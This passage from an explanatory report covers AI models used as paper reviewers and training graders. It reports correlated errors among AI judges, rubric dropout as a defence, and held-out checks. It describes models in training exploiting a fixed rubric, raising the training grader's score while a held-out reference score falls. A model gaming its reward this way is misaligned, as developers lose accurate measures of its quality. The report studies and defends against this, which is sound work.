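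Instructions also mattered. When asked in one sentence to write a referee report, Claude Code caught 29% of the astrophysics errors and wrote no programs to check calculations. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 programs and caught 61%. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested OpenReviewer-8B, a small model that other researchers had trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. It caught less than 2% of the errors in either field. Its size may be the main reason, but the result shows that learning to write like a reviewer doesn't guarantee that a model can find mistakes.

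For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on unaltered papers were clearly false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Of those raised by the leading models, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A developer using these systems as graders should therefore have software or a person confirm a mathematical objection before lowering the score. These error rates are uncertain because other AI models decided whether many of the comments were false.

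Both 2026 tests used systems from the first half of that year or earlier, and newer models may catch more errors. Planted errors also have the same limits here as in the trials with human reviewers.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

If AI judges made independent mistakes, a large panel of them would be extremely reliable. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on short language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated and calculated how many independent judges would carry the same information:

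effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine models were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, about the same as the best single model at 71.8%. On two other sets, the vote did worse than the best single model, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

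These models were fairly old and the questions had little in common with expert work, but later studies of other tasks found similar correlations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had more correlated errors (0.36 to 0.39) than different models did on average (0.24). In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still beat every individual judge, despite their correlated errors. Errors were more correlated within a family of models (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

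Litvak's results differ from Kohli's partly because the researchers combined the judges differently. Litvak's eleven systems together caught many more errors than the best one alone, but an error counted as caught if any system mentioned it. Kohli took a majority vote, in which several weaker judges can outvote the best one. Counting every objection also adds up the systems' false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

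Even so, Litvak's systems tended to miss the same errors. If each had missed errors independently at its own overall rate, the chance that all eleven would miss a particular error would have been about 0.015%. Together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors, but they missed seven.

A developer should therefore not treat unanimous approval from AI graders as near-certain proof that an answer is good. To find out how much a panel adds, the developer could plant errors of known types and see which types every grader misses. People or software could then check for those types.

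### Changing the rubric during training

A model in training can exploit a fixed rubric because the same criteria earn points every time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried randomly dropping about 30% or 50% of a question's criteria at each training step and scoring the answers on the rest. They used the same criteria for all 16 answers to a question, since otherwise an answer could win just by getting an easier set.

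Yang and colleagues trained their models using scores from a cheap model, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 training steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade answers to a separate set of questions. They used Claude's scores as the reference score. Claude was a held-out grader, meaning its scores never affected training. The table gives the results for their largest model.

| Reference score | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
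|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best during training | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average late in training | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, best during training | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, average late in training | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the medical reference score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap grader's score kept rising. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropout usually helped smaller models too, by up to 3 points in medicine and 5.3 in science, although one gained nothing in medicine with half the criteria dropped. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

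The best scores were similar with and without dropout, especially in medicine, so a developer who stopped training when the reference score peaked would have gained almost as much as one who used dropout. Dropout is more valuable when the developer doesn't know exactly when to stop.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they grouped similar criteria and dropped them together. When they instead gave more weight to the criteria that best separated a model's answers, the late medical score fell to 27.0, below the result with no intervention. They suggest that this weighting put more pressure on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

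Dropout can't correct a rubric that ranks the wrong answer higher. The bicarbonate rubric scored the answer with the dangerous full dose above the short, correct one. If each criterion had a 50% chance of being dropped, the dangerous answer would still score higher half the time and lower only about a third of the time, with ties otherwise. To fix this, someone has to notice the problem and change the weights.

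### Checks that stay outside training

Developers can test a model on questions with known answers without using the results in training. For other questions, an expert can examine a random sample of the model's answers much more thoroughly than the training grader does. If 2% of answers contain a certain serious flaw, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them, though the expert still has to be able to recognize the flaw. Checking 200 answers at an hour each would take 200 hours, less than a third of the time physicians spent correcting rubrics for ClinAlign.

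Adding a successful check to the reward can improve the model, but training then favors any answer that passes the check, whether or not it is good. If Yang and colleagues had used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the training score, they would have needed another grader to find out whether the model was exploiting it.

A check can influence the final model even if it never enters the reward. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the highest reference score. If random error in that score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the released version's score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. The developer has made the same mistake as a researcher who runs 20 analyses and reports the best one. An accurate estimate would require questions that played no part in training the model or choosing which version to release.
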